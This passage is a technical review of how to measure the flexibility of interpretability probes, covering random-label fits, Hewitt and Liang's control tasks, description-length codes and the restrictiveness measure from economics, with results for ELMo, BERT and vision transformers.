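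For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity from the weight matrix W alone, using its rank and its nuclear norm. The rank is the number of independent directions in the vectors that the probe can use. The nuclear norm is the sum of W's singular values, the factors by which W stretches vectors along its main directions. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes with a limit on the rank and 50 with varying penalties on the nuclear norm.

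For the second pair of measures, they trained 50 MLPs per combination, varying the number of hidden layers (zero to five), the units in each layer (32 to 1,024) and the dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained each architecture once on the real tags and again on shuffled tags. Its accuracy on the shuffled training tags is the "label-shuffled" complexity. They shuffled the tags word by word, so two occurrences of "love" could receive different tags. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead give each word type one answer and use held-out accuracy. In a third, "fully shuffled" version, they also scrambled the word sequences so that a probe could not use sentence structure to memorise the tags.

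When the nuclear norm was low, one-hot vectors gave the best tagging accuracy in every language. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either fastText or one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues call this result nonsensical; taken literally, it would mean that BERT has learned less about parts of speech than a list of words. They attribute it to rewarding simple probes. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which one-hot vectors provide directly. Word identity is also unusually useful for this task. In English, a lookup table that returns each word's most common tag scored 86%.

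The comparison also unfairly favoured the one-hot vectors, because training adjusted them along with the probe while all the other representations stayed fixed. If training makes these vectors ten times longer and W ten times smaller, every prediction stays the same but the nuclear norm falls by a factor of ten. Some of the probe's apparent simplicity may therefore have come from changes to the vectors, which the nuclear norm does not measure. This rescaling does not change rank, and the results for rank showed a similar trend, but training could still have arranged the one-hot vectors to suit a low-rank probe.

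Among the MLP probes, those that memorised least tagged almost as accurately as those that memorised most. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that tagging and arc labelling were too easy, and turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Their parser passed each word's vector through MLPs and scored every pair of words. They removed the component that normally lets such a parser combine information across the sentence, so the context had to come from the vectors. For the random-label version, they shuffled the answers within each sentence.

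The English hypervolumes with label-shuffled complexity were:

| Representation | Tagging | Arc labelling | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Random vectors | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot vectors | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

ALBERT scored 0.57 on parsing and RoBERTa 0.54. BERT also led fastText clearly in Basque and Finnish and by less in Turkish, but was slightly behind in Marathi, at 0.25 to 0.27. Pimentel and colleagues took the parsing results as evidence that contextual networks encode much more syntax than fixed word vectors. The gap in English is large enough to make that convincing. The ranking still depends on the measure of complexity, since one-hot vectors were again ahead on parsing when the nuclear norm was very low.

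In these plots, label-shuffled complexity depends on the representation as well as the MLP. FastText gives every occurrence of "love" the same vector, so a probe must give every occurrence the same tag. If the tags are assigned by coin flip, a probe can match at most 75% of them on average for a word that occurs twice, and about 54% for a word that occurs 100 times. BERT's vectors for a word differ between sentences, so they don't impose this limit. The same MLP can therefore have a lower measured complexity on fastText than on BERT, which increases fastText's hypervolume even if its accuracy on real tags stays the same.

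The fully shuffled parsing results in English suggest the same conclusion. The MLPs came from the same family and the labels were just as random, but the probes memorised much less when the vectors came from scrambled text. On tagging, scrambling the text made almost no difference to the hypervolumes.

### Random labels and image networks

Becker and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on what happens when the probe stays the same and the representation changes. They trained a vision transformer (ViT), a 12-layer image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels, which stayed the same throughout training. They trained a single linear layer, the random label prediction head, to predict this label from the network's last features. The random labels affected only the head, so the classifier learned as if the head weren't there.

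By the end of training, the head correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels. Chance accuracy was 0.001%, compared with 50% for random binary labels. The head's accuracy began to rise shortly before the classifier started to overfit, at around the twentieth pass through the data.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the head had simply needed that long to train. They froze copies of the network at different stages and trained a new head on each, always with the same starting weights and the same random labels. The head trained on the copy with untrained weights failed to fit the labels. In another experiment, they attached a head to every layer of the network. Accuracy was close to 0% after the first layer and high in the later ones.

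The first layer must have retained plenty of information about individual images, or the later layers could not have distinguished them. With the training it received, the head could not turn that information into labels. Its measured fit is only a lower bound on the best fit a linear head could achieve, because vectors that lie close together may require very large weights to separate, and ordinary training might not reach those weights even if they exist. The experiment shows that the random-label fit of a fixed architecture and training procedure depends heavily on the representation, but it doesn't rule out that some linear layer could have done better on the first-layer features.

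Becker and colleagues also compared heads trained on the same layer. They trained a ViT with a penalty that discouraged its features from revealing the random labels, then froze it and trained a new head on the last layer. The new head fitted 14.65% of the labels, compared with about 70% without the penalty. The images, random labels and type of head were also the same, and only the network's weights differed.

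Later layers do not always make random labels easier for a probe to memorise. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, the probe's accuracy on random labels peaked at layer 7 of 12 and then declined.

### Capacity belongs to the probe and the representation together

Becker and colleagues interpret random-label accuracy as a measure of the network. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), a forerunner of their paper, argues that a random label is unrelated to what an image shows, so a head can predict it only if the features identify the individual image. They support this interpretation by training whole networks of different widths on random labels. The accuracy of those networks correlated at 0.93 with the accuracy of heads attached to networks that had learned the real classes.

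Other experiments by Becker and colleagues show that the head also matters. When there were ten possible random labels and the head had a hidden layer, accuracy rose with the size of that layer. A small linear head could fit the labels of a small set of images but not those of the full dataset. The team concludes that the network is the main influence as long as the head is large enough. Researchers who limit their probes often choose not to meet that condition.

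Some studies of neural representations use a measure whose definition fixes the probe as a linear classifier. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) uses manifold capacity, which groups all the vectors for one category of object into a cloud and gives each cloud a random positive or negative label. The capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension that a flat boundary can usually separate by label. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) applies a similar measure to language models, but separates one category at a time from the rest. Both papers describe the result as a property of the representation, which is reasonable because the probe is always of the same kind.

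Probing researchers use nearly the same kind of number to describe the probe. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a complexity measure should state whether it applies to a family of models or to one trained model, and whether it measures what the family can fit or what training tends to favour. For Rademacher complexity, the description also needs to include the representation, because the probe's inputs are the network's activations.

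The two bounds for linear probes in the previous section lead to the same conclusion without any experiment, since both depend on the activations. When the size of the probe's weights is limited, doubling every activation has the same effect as doubling that limit. There is no general way to split a single value between the probe and the network.

Controlled comparisons are still possible. If two probes fit random labels differently on the same vectors, the difference comes from the probes and their training. If the same probe, trained the same way, fits random labels differently on two layers, the difference comes from the layers, though it may only reflect overall scale, which can be removed by standardising the activations first. If both the probe and the layer change, their effects are mixed.

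Suppose a linear probe has a random-label fit of 0.1 on layer 2 and 0.6 on layer 10. If its accuracy on real training tags is also higher on layer 10, memorisation could explain some or all of the increase, even though the probe hasn't changed. The researcher should report a separate fit for each layer, along with the number of examples and the training settings. The source of the examples also matters. Becker and colleagues trained their heads on the network's own training images, which its features may distinguish more easily than new ones. A researcher who wants to know a probe's capacity on new sentences therefore has to measure it on sentences the network wasn't trained on.

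## What do control tasks and description length measure that random labels do not?

Researchers judge probes by their accuracy on new sentences, which memorising random labels does not improve. A high random-label fit therefore shows that training accuracy is poor evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the held-out accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. Measuring that requires an arbitrary task whose answers also apply to new text.

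### One random answer per word type

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks by assigning random labels to word types instead of individual examples. A word type is a distinct word, such as "love", and each occurrence is a token. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word type, with common tags drawn more often, and gave that tag to all its tokens. If they drew "adverb" for "love", it counts as an adverb in both "love is blind" and "they love music". For dependencies, they randomly assigned each type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

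They trained a probe on these answers and scored it on held-out sentences. To do well, a probe has to identify the word from h and store a random answer for each word. Grammar doesn't help because the answers are unrelated to it. The maximum accuracy is the share of held-out tokens whose type appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Random labels drawn separately for each example are, in one respect, harder to fit than a control task's labels. When a word has the same vector in every sentence, a probe can't match different labels for its occurrences. In a control task, every occurrence of the word has the same label, so the probe can match them all.

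For linear probes with weights of length at most B, the earlier formula gives the size of this advantage on the training set. Suppose each word type occurs m times and always has the same vector. Giving all of a word's occurrences the same coin flip raises the complexity bound from B√(M²/n) to B√(mM²/n), where M² is again the mean squared length of the vectors. With 100 occurrences per word, the bound is ten times larger. If a word's vectors in different sentences are instead perpendicular to each other, sharing the coin flip doesn't change the bound. A probe's score on a control task therefore depends on both how much the probe can store and how similar a word's vectors are across contexts.

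### Selectivity in the ELMo experiments

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on its control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using hidden layers of 1,000 units for the MLPs and no regularisation:

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
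| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For pairs of words, the bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe. The paper's running text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but that figure is for a version trained with dropout.

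The MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tagging task and by 21.6 on the control task. It used almost all of its extra flexibility to memorise arbitrary answers. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, getting 71.2% of the control answers right.

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways to limit the probes. Dropout, the most popular, slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging, although it helped the linear and bilinear probes. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging. Training on 1% or 10% of the sentences made tagging probes more selective but lowered accuracy too much on dependencies, where a well-chosen weight penalty worked better.

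Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective change for tagging. Tagging accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. The smaller MLP has about 11,000 weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, but it still memorised more of the control answers. So the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

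The MLP's score of 92.8% on the control task shows that it could have used a word-by-word table for tagging, but not that it did. A table alone would not be enough, since the lookup table in the *Pareto Probing* experiments scored only 86%, though on a different set of texts. The roughly 11 points between that score and the MLP's 97% on tagging must come from context, which control tasks leave out.

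Selectivity and accuracy also rank ELMo's two contextual layers in opposite orders. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher tagging accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may predict tags partly from word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

The reversal came almost entirely from the control task, where accuracy fell by 6.0 points between the first layer and the second, while real accuracy fell by 0.6. This is good evidence that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but it isn't direct evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better, since a layer can become more selective just by obscuring which word it encodes. The reversal also didn't occur in every case. For dependencies, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on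 the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), while the MLP was more selective on the second.

### Shuffled labels scored on held-out data

Many researchers now run a control in which they shuffle the labels example by example, as for a random-label fit, but score the probe on held-out data, as for a control task. This combination provides almost no information about the probe's flexibility.

| Random answers | Scored on | What a high score requires |
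|---|---|---|
| One per example | Training data | Fitting arbitrary labels |
| One per example | Held-out data | Luck or a fault in the experiment |
| One per word type | Held-out data | Reading word identity and storing a table |

As with the shuffled labels in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, even a probe that memorised every training label should score near chance.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) is another example. It trains linear probes to detect five factors in a language model's judgements of blame and responsibility, such as whether a person acted intentionally. As a control, the researchers shuffled the training labels but not the test labels. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes, so always guessing the more common class scores only 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near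 chance in all five models, while the real probes approached 90% for intention and obligation in the larger models.

This served the researchers' purpose, but the control would have given the same result for a probe with a million hidden units. Two of their other controls tell us more about where the scores came from. In one, they trained a classifier on short character sequences from the story text, and in the three larger models the probes scored higher than this classifier at most layers.

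The faults that such a control can reveal depend on when the researcher shuffles the labels. Suppose some examples are in both the training and test sets by mistake. If the researcher shuffled all the labels before splitting the dataset, each duplicated example has the same shuffled label in both sets, and a probe that memorised it will score above chance. If the researcher shuffled only the training labels, the test copy still has its real label, so the control does not reveal the overlap.

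Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, also varied the size of the probe. They studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and trained probes to predict what fraction of a task remained. To check whether a flexible probe could fit any labels, they trained a linear probe and MLPs with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units on both real and shuffled labels. They found a large gap between real and shuffled labels even for the largest probes, and took it as evidence that progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

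Whether that follows depends on which errors they compared. They shuffled the labels across all the examples, divided the recordings into training and validation sets, and kept each probe's best validation error. They also recorded training errors, but the paper doesn't specify whether the reported gap is in training or validation error.

If the gap is in validation error, probe size could hardly have affected the shuffled result. The labels fall evenly from 1 at the start of each recording to almost 0 at the end, so always predicting 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25, and no probe can be expected to do better on shuffled labels. A probe that memorised its training labels might instead make predictions scattered between 0 and 1, with an average error of about 0.33. But keeping only the best validation error from the whole of training would hide this increase, because that error would come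 from an epoch before memorisation began. A gap in training error at the end of training would test flexibility.

A large gap also doesn't show what the probe has detected. The linear probe on the same layer accounted for 95% of the variation in progress. But its output hardly changed when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction. They concluded that the probe was probably using the images, not the instruction.

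Control tasks in the style of Hewitt and Liang would be hard to build for either study because they need inputs that recur, as words do. Camera frames and stories rarely repeat exactly, so giving each one its own random answer would be the same as giving every example a random label. A researcher would first have to group the inputs, for instance by the object in the instruction, and then assign one random answer to each group.

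### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed or how complicated it had to be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this by treating the probe as a method of compression. In this setup, a sender has the vectors and the tags, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message short.

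The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost of the probe has to be counted too. The online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ tags without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each for K possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ),

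where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ tags, and the inner sum runs over the words in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later step roughly doubled the amount sent.

Suppose a researcher sends 800 noun and verb tags and compares two layers:

| Words | Bits per word, layer A | Bits per word, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
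| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total bits | 170 | 330 |

The final probes have equal losses, but layer B takes almost twice as many bits because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern.

In the online code, the probe always predicts tags it hasn't yet trained on, so the code length doesn't measure how well the probe can fit random labels. Encoding 800 coin flips takes at least 800 bits on average, whatever the probe. A flexible probe that finds false patterns in the earlier flips will need more. If it is 90% confident in each guess and right half the time, it uses 1.74 bits per flip.

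Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Lengths are in thousands of bits, and layer 0 gives each word a single vector regardless of context:

| ELMo layer | Tag accuracy | Control accuracy | Tag code length | Control code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
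| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real tags, so selectivity was negative. But the control labels took far more bits to encode than the real tags did. Voita and Titov read this as a case where accuracy is misleading and description length should be trusted instead.

Part of that difference would appear with any network and any probe, however, because the random answer for one word reveals nothing about the answer for another, so the code must specify each one separately. With 30,000 word types and 4 bits of uncertainty per answer, the control task would need at least 120,000 bits on average. Real tags need fewer bits because similar words tend to share them. The control task's longer code therefore reflects differences between the two tasks, and only partly the properties of ELMo.

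The rise from 302 to 717 across the layers is more informative because the task stayed the same. The probe needed more data to learn the table as word identity became harder to read. This fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that control accuracy falls from the first contextual layer to the second.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which pays for the probe's weights explicitly. Its length is

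KL(β‖α) + the expected cost of the tags,

where α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β has moved from α. The less precisely the weights need to be specified, the less they cost. Their version also removes unneeded units during training. On layer 1, both tasks began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training on real tags left inputs of 55 and 35 units to the last two stages of the probe, while the control task left 272 and 260.

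Rademacher complexity doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't depend on the correct tags. Description length reflects how much of its available flexibility a probe needs to fit a particular set of labels, so it meets the requirement that a measure account for the difficulty of the property.

Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Across ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, the online code for real tags on layer 1 stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the ten probes, but both codes were always longer for the control task. Changing the random starting weights could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

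The control code lengths varied much more, from 477,000 to 790,000 bits on layer 1. The longest codes came from the narrowest probes, which had the least capacity to store a table. Description length therefore depends on capacity when the task requires a lot of it.

### Removing the effect of dataset size

If a representation leaves any uncertainty about the tags, every additional word adds bits to the description length. In the example above, another 800 words at 0.05 bits each would raise the totals to 210 and 370, although neither layer has changed. More seriously, the ranking of two layers can depend on how much data the researcher collected.

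*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the better of two representations depends on the size of the dataset. The correct label is 1 if a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw bits. The noisy copy is better on small datasets because it is useful immediately, but its predictions never become perfect. The raw bits look useless until there are enough examples to work out the rule, after which they allow perfect predictions.

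The same effect appeared in ELMo. With 461 words, layer 0 had the shortest description length for part-of-speech tags. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest and layer 0 the longest.

Their remedy is to choose a target loss ε and count only the cost above it. Surplus description length is

Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on i examples. The sum stops growing once the probe reaches the target. In the 800-word example, with ε = 0.05 bits, layer A has a surplus of 130 bits and layer B 290, and further words leave both figures the same. A simpler version, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach the target.

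For a target loss of 0.1, layer 1 of ELMo needed about 238,000 words and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 hadn't reached the target by the end of the data. With only 461 words, no layer had reached it, so the method gave lower bounds instead of ranking the layers. This is an advantage over description length, which always produces a ranking. But the result still depends on the target loss, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the probe and how it is trained.

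Capacity still matters for how accurate such estimates are. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts generalisation bounds to control tasks and description length. If a bound limits the error of an ordinary probe result to B, the limit for the difference between a real task and its control is 2B, since each result can be off by B. For the online code, the limit is B multiplied by a constant and by n/t₁, which is 1,000 when the first block is 0.1% of the data.

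Their worked example makes these bounds look more useful than they are because it miscounts the possible probes. A linear probe with 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible settings, but the example counts 2³² × 4,097. With 65,536 training examples, correcting the count raises the limit on the error from 0.039 to 1.67. An error in accuracy can't exceed 1, so the corrected limit is uninformative. Their experiments suggest that the recommended sample sizes may still work, but this bound doesn't explain why.

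### How far the measures agree

Probing researchers have disagreed about whether control tasks are needed. Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between probing for a property and learning the task. They replaced the control task with a control function, which keeps the real tags but swaps the representation for a less informative one. They estimated how much information the network's vectors add by measuring how much lower the loss is with those vectors than with the substitute.

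Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two approaches are nearly equivalent. They began with the probe's loss, which is

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

The loss can be low because the representation contains a lot of information about the tags, or because the probe's predictions are close to the best possible (a small KL). On this basis, they defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation contains and what the probe has learned. They then showed that measuring selectivity by loss and using a control function both give errors that are a difference between two KL terms.

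That derivation assumes that the control answers are independent of the representation. If they were, no probe could beat chance on them, yet Hewitt and Liang's MLP scored 92.8%. Answers assigned by word type depend on the word, which the representation reveals. Without the assumption, the difference in loss between the control task and the real one is

[I(T; R) − KL] − [I(C; R) − KL_C] + constant,

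where C is the control answer and KL_C is the probe's shortfall on the control task. For a network that loses no information, I(T; R) and I(C; R) are the same at every layer. Any change in this difference between layers then comes from the two KL terms, meaning from how well the probe learned tagging and how well it learned the table. Selectivity by loss therefore compares the ease of learning two functions, and the amount of information drops out.

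Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that ease of learning can strongly affect such estimates in a 24-layer speech model. The information that a linear probe recovered about spoken words peaked in the middle layers, although the true amount cannot increase with depth. They recovered more when they also retrained all the later layers, which in effect made the probe much larger.

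Zhu and Rudzicz also tested whether the two criteria agree in practice, by training probes with over 10,000 settings on three languages and ranking the settings by selectivity and by the control-function criterion. They describe the rankings as agreeing highly, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations they use for comparison, between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion, were just as weak, at 0.06 to 0.18. The results support some shared rules of thumb, such as preferring smaller probes and a slight penalty on the weights, but don't show that a researcher could use either criterion in place of the other.

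The choice of measure can change which of ELMo's two contextual layers ranks higher. In Voita and Titov's results, accuracy and description length on the real tags both favour layer 1, but selectivity and the gap between the code lengths for the control task and the real one favour layer 2. The first two measure how easily a probe can learn tags from a layer, while the other two measure how much more easily it can learn tags than arbitrary facts about words.

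Neither question covers a probe that learns from the training tags that "love" after "they" is a verb. If the layer makes neighbouring words easy to read, such a probe may learn the rule from few examples and get a short description length, even though the network did none of the tagging. The control score can't detect this, because the control answers never depend on neighbouring words. Detecting it would take random rules that do depend on context. Restrictiveness leaves the choice of random rules to the researcher, and control tasks are one special case.

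## What is restrictiveness, and can it replace random labels with more relevant ones?

Economists have a problem much like the one with probes. A model of how people value gambles may fit experimental data because it describes people correctly, or because it could have fitted almost any data. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) proposes a measure called restrictiveness to distinguish these cases. Like Rademacher complexity, it depends on how well a model fits made-up data, but the researcher chooses what kind of data to make up. For a probe, the made-up labels could follow random rules that depend on neighbouring words, which control tasks leave out.

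### How restrictiveness works

A rule, in this framework, is a function from inputs to outcomes. The researcher chooses an eligible set, which contains every rule that would be reasonable for the problem, and an error d(f, g), which measures how far the predictions of f are from the rule g. They draw rules at random from the eligible set, find the function in the model class F that comes closest to each one, and average the errors that remain. Dividing by the average error of a simple baseline gives

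r(F) = E_g [ inf over f in F of d(f, g) ] / E_g [ d(f_base, g) ].

If the baseline belongs to F, r is between 0 and 1. A model with r = 0 can fit every eligible rule, and a model with r = 1 does no better than the baseline. More flexible models therefore have lower restrictiveness but higher Rademacher complexity.

Suppose there are only two inputs and each outcome is a number between 0 and 1, so every rule is a point in a square. One model allows all rules in which the second outcome is larger than the first, which is half the square. Another divides the square into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Both fit half of the eligible rules exactly, but every rule the second model excludes is close to one it allows. Restrictiveness is the average distance from a random rule to the nearest allowed one, divided by the average distance to a baseline, here the centre of the square. For the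 first model, these distances are 0.118 and 0.383, so its restrictiveness is about 0.3. Fudenberg and colleagues put the second model's restrictiveness at about 0.02.

Their main application uses 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. In an earlier experiment, 179 people had stated the sure payment they considered as good as each lottery. The eligible rules had to keep this payment between the two prizes and raise it whenever the lottery improved. The baseline was the lottery's average payout. The team compared two models of choice under risk. Cumulative prospect theory lets people misjudge probabilities, while disappointment aversion lets them dislike outcomes below what they thought the lottery was worth.

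| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Completeness measures how well a model fits the real data:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

The lowest possible error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that researchers can estimate it with a lookup table when every input occurs many times, and otherwise use a flexible learning algorithm. Probing researchers would usually need the learning algorithm, because sentences rarely repeat.

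Prospect theory achieved 95% of the possible improvement over the baseline. But its average error on made-up data was also only about a quarter of the baseline's, so it would have fitted many other patterns of behaviour well. Disappointment aversion rules out more patterns, but the real data often followed the ones it rules out. Neither model is better on both measures, so if only these two are compared, both are on the frontier between fit to real data and restrictiveness. *Pareto Probing* drew a similar frontier between a probe's accuracy and its complexity.

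Counting parameters would have been a poor substitute for measuring restrictiveness. Two models of how people play unfamiliar games were almost equally restrictive, although one has two parameters and the other has one.

### An exact link with Rademacher complexity

Random labels turn out to be a special case of this framework. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, prove this for a fixed sample h₁, …, hₙ and functions with outputs between −1 and +1. They use an error based on correlation,

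d(f, g) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ f(hᵢ) g(hᵢ),

which is 0 if f matches a rule of +1s and −1s everywhere and 2 if it is always opposite. The proof is short:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that no two sampled inputs share one. Let the eligible set contain every rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each cell.
2. Drawing one of these rules uniformly is the same as tossing a fair coin for each cell. Each sampled input has its own cell, so the sample receives independent coin-flip labels.
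3. For any set of labels, the lowest error in the class is one minus the highest agreement.
4. Average over all the rules. The average lowest error, which Ellis and Neff call the empirical approximation error ê, then satisfies R̂(F) = 1 − ê.

This covers only the numerator of the restrictiveness ratio. The denominator is 1, because any fixed baseline has an average agreement of 0 with coin flips, and so an average error of 1. Restrictiveness is therefore exactly 1 − R̂(F) on a fixed sample with coin-flip rules and a fixed baseline.

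The earlier example of three points on a line shows this. Thresholds fit six of the eight labellings exactly and have an error of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 on each of the other two. The average error is therefore (2 × 2/3)/8 = 1/6, which is one minus the Rademacher complexity of 5/6.

For Rademacher complexity to equal 1 − ê, the sampled inputs must all be different. If b and c are the same number, the Rademacher complexity is 2/3, because two coin flips may give that number conflicting labels. But a rule has to give b and c the same label, and thresholds can fit every such rule, so ê is 0 and 1 − ê is 1. Probing data often contain repeated inputs. FastText gives every occurrence of "love" the same vector, and a decoder-only model gives the same vector to "The" at the start of every sentence.

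Ellis and Neff prove that, when only the sample size is known, small enough cells make the two quantities as close as desired on average. This requires that no single input has a positive probability of appearing.

### What happens as the sample grows

Ellis and Neff object to coin-flip rules because these rules stop distinguishing between models when there is enough data. As the number of examples grows, Rademacher complexity goes to zero for every class of finite VC dimension. For a linear probe on 1,000 numbers, the earlier VC bound falls from 0.34 with 100,000 examples to 0.016 with 100 million. The complexity of a fixed-size MLP with bounded outputs also goes to zero, even though the MLP can draw curved boundaries that the linear probe can't. In the limit, both probes have a restrictiveness of 1.

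In economics, this makes expected utility theory look exactly as restrictive as a generalisation that also allows people to avoid gambles with unknown odds. Economists want a measure that distinguishes the two theories.

The objection is weaker for probes, because researchers measure a probe's flexibility at the sample size they have. A random-label fit is almost meaningless unless that sample size is reported with it. On vectors of 1,000 numbers, a linear classifier can fit random labels for up to about 2,000 examples, and a network with 1,000 hidden units can fit them for up to millions, by the earlier estimate. Random labels clearly distinguish the two at any sample size between those limits.

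Economists have disagreed about what causes the problem. In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (March 2026), Fudenberg, Gao and You accepted an earlier version of the result but blamed the problem on the correlation-based error. They called this error "poorly suited" to measuring how restrictive economic models are, because it came from a theory of worst-case guarantees. They recommended squared error instead, and also showed that when all the outputs are +1 or −1, the correlation-based error is twice the proportion of wrong answers.

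Ellis and Neff blame the coin-flip rules, and they have the better argument. No class of finite VC dimension can fit an endless series of coin flips, so its best prediction under squared error is about 0 everywhere. Every class that contains this prediction ends up with the same error. Ellis and Neff show this with offset Rademacher complexity, a variant that corresponds to squared error and can have the same limit for all such classes.

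Changing the rules solves the problem, even with the original error measure. If the eligible rules are curved boundaries that an MLP can represent, the MLP has a restrictiveness of 0 and the linear probe has a higher value, however large the sample. The applications in the March paper used both squared error and smooth, structured rules, so they can't show that the error measure made the difference. For part-of-speech tagging, the proportion of wrong answers is the natural error measure, and there is no reason to replace it.

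### A guarantee for rules that only go up

The generalisation bound for Rademacher complexity relies on coin flips, so it doesn't automatically carry over to other eligible sets. Ellis and Neff prove a replacement under extra conditions:

average worst gap ≤ D − eₙ.

The worst gap is the largest difference between population error and sample error over all functions in the class. The average is over samples and eligible rules. The lowest error that any function in the class achieves on a sample of n inputs is eₙ on average. D is the average error of the worse of two constant predictions, always +1 and always −1. Which one is worse may depend on the other inputs.

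The main condition is that no function in the class and no eligible rule may decrease as one input, T, increases with the others held fixed. This is natural for lotteries, since people should not value a lottery less when the chance of the larger prize goes up. The error must also be of a suitable kind, such as squared or absolute error.

Ellis and Neff give an example in which the bound is exact. People choose between a sure payment of c dollars and a 50% chance of 3c dollars, with c drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Under the true rule, people take the gamble when c is below 1 and the sure payment otherwise. The model can only predict the same choice for every c, so it is wrong half the time. In a sample of 100 choices, the better of its two possible predictions has an average error rate 3.98 percentage points below 50%, and this difference equals D − eₙ.

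The condition is doubtful for activations. T would have to be one of the numbers in h, or some other fixed direction, and a linear probe satisfies the condition only if its weight on T isn't negative, but ordinary training allows either sign. The rules are a bigger problem, because nothing implies that raising one activation while holding the others fixed should always make a word more noun-like, and random answers for each word type wouldn't follow such a pattern.

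The condition can also hold trivially. In a vector of 1,000 numbers, the other 999 may already determine the input, so that each combination of them occurs with only one value of T. The rules then have no range of T over which to increase, and D is just the largest possible error.

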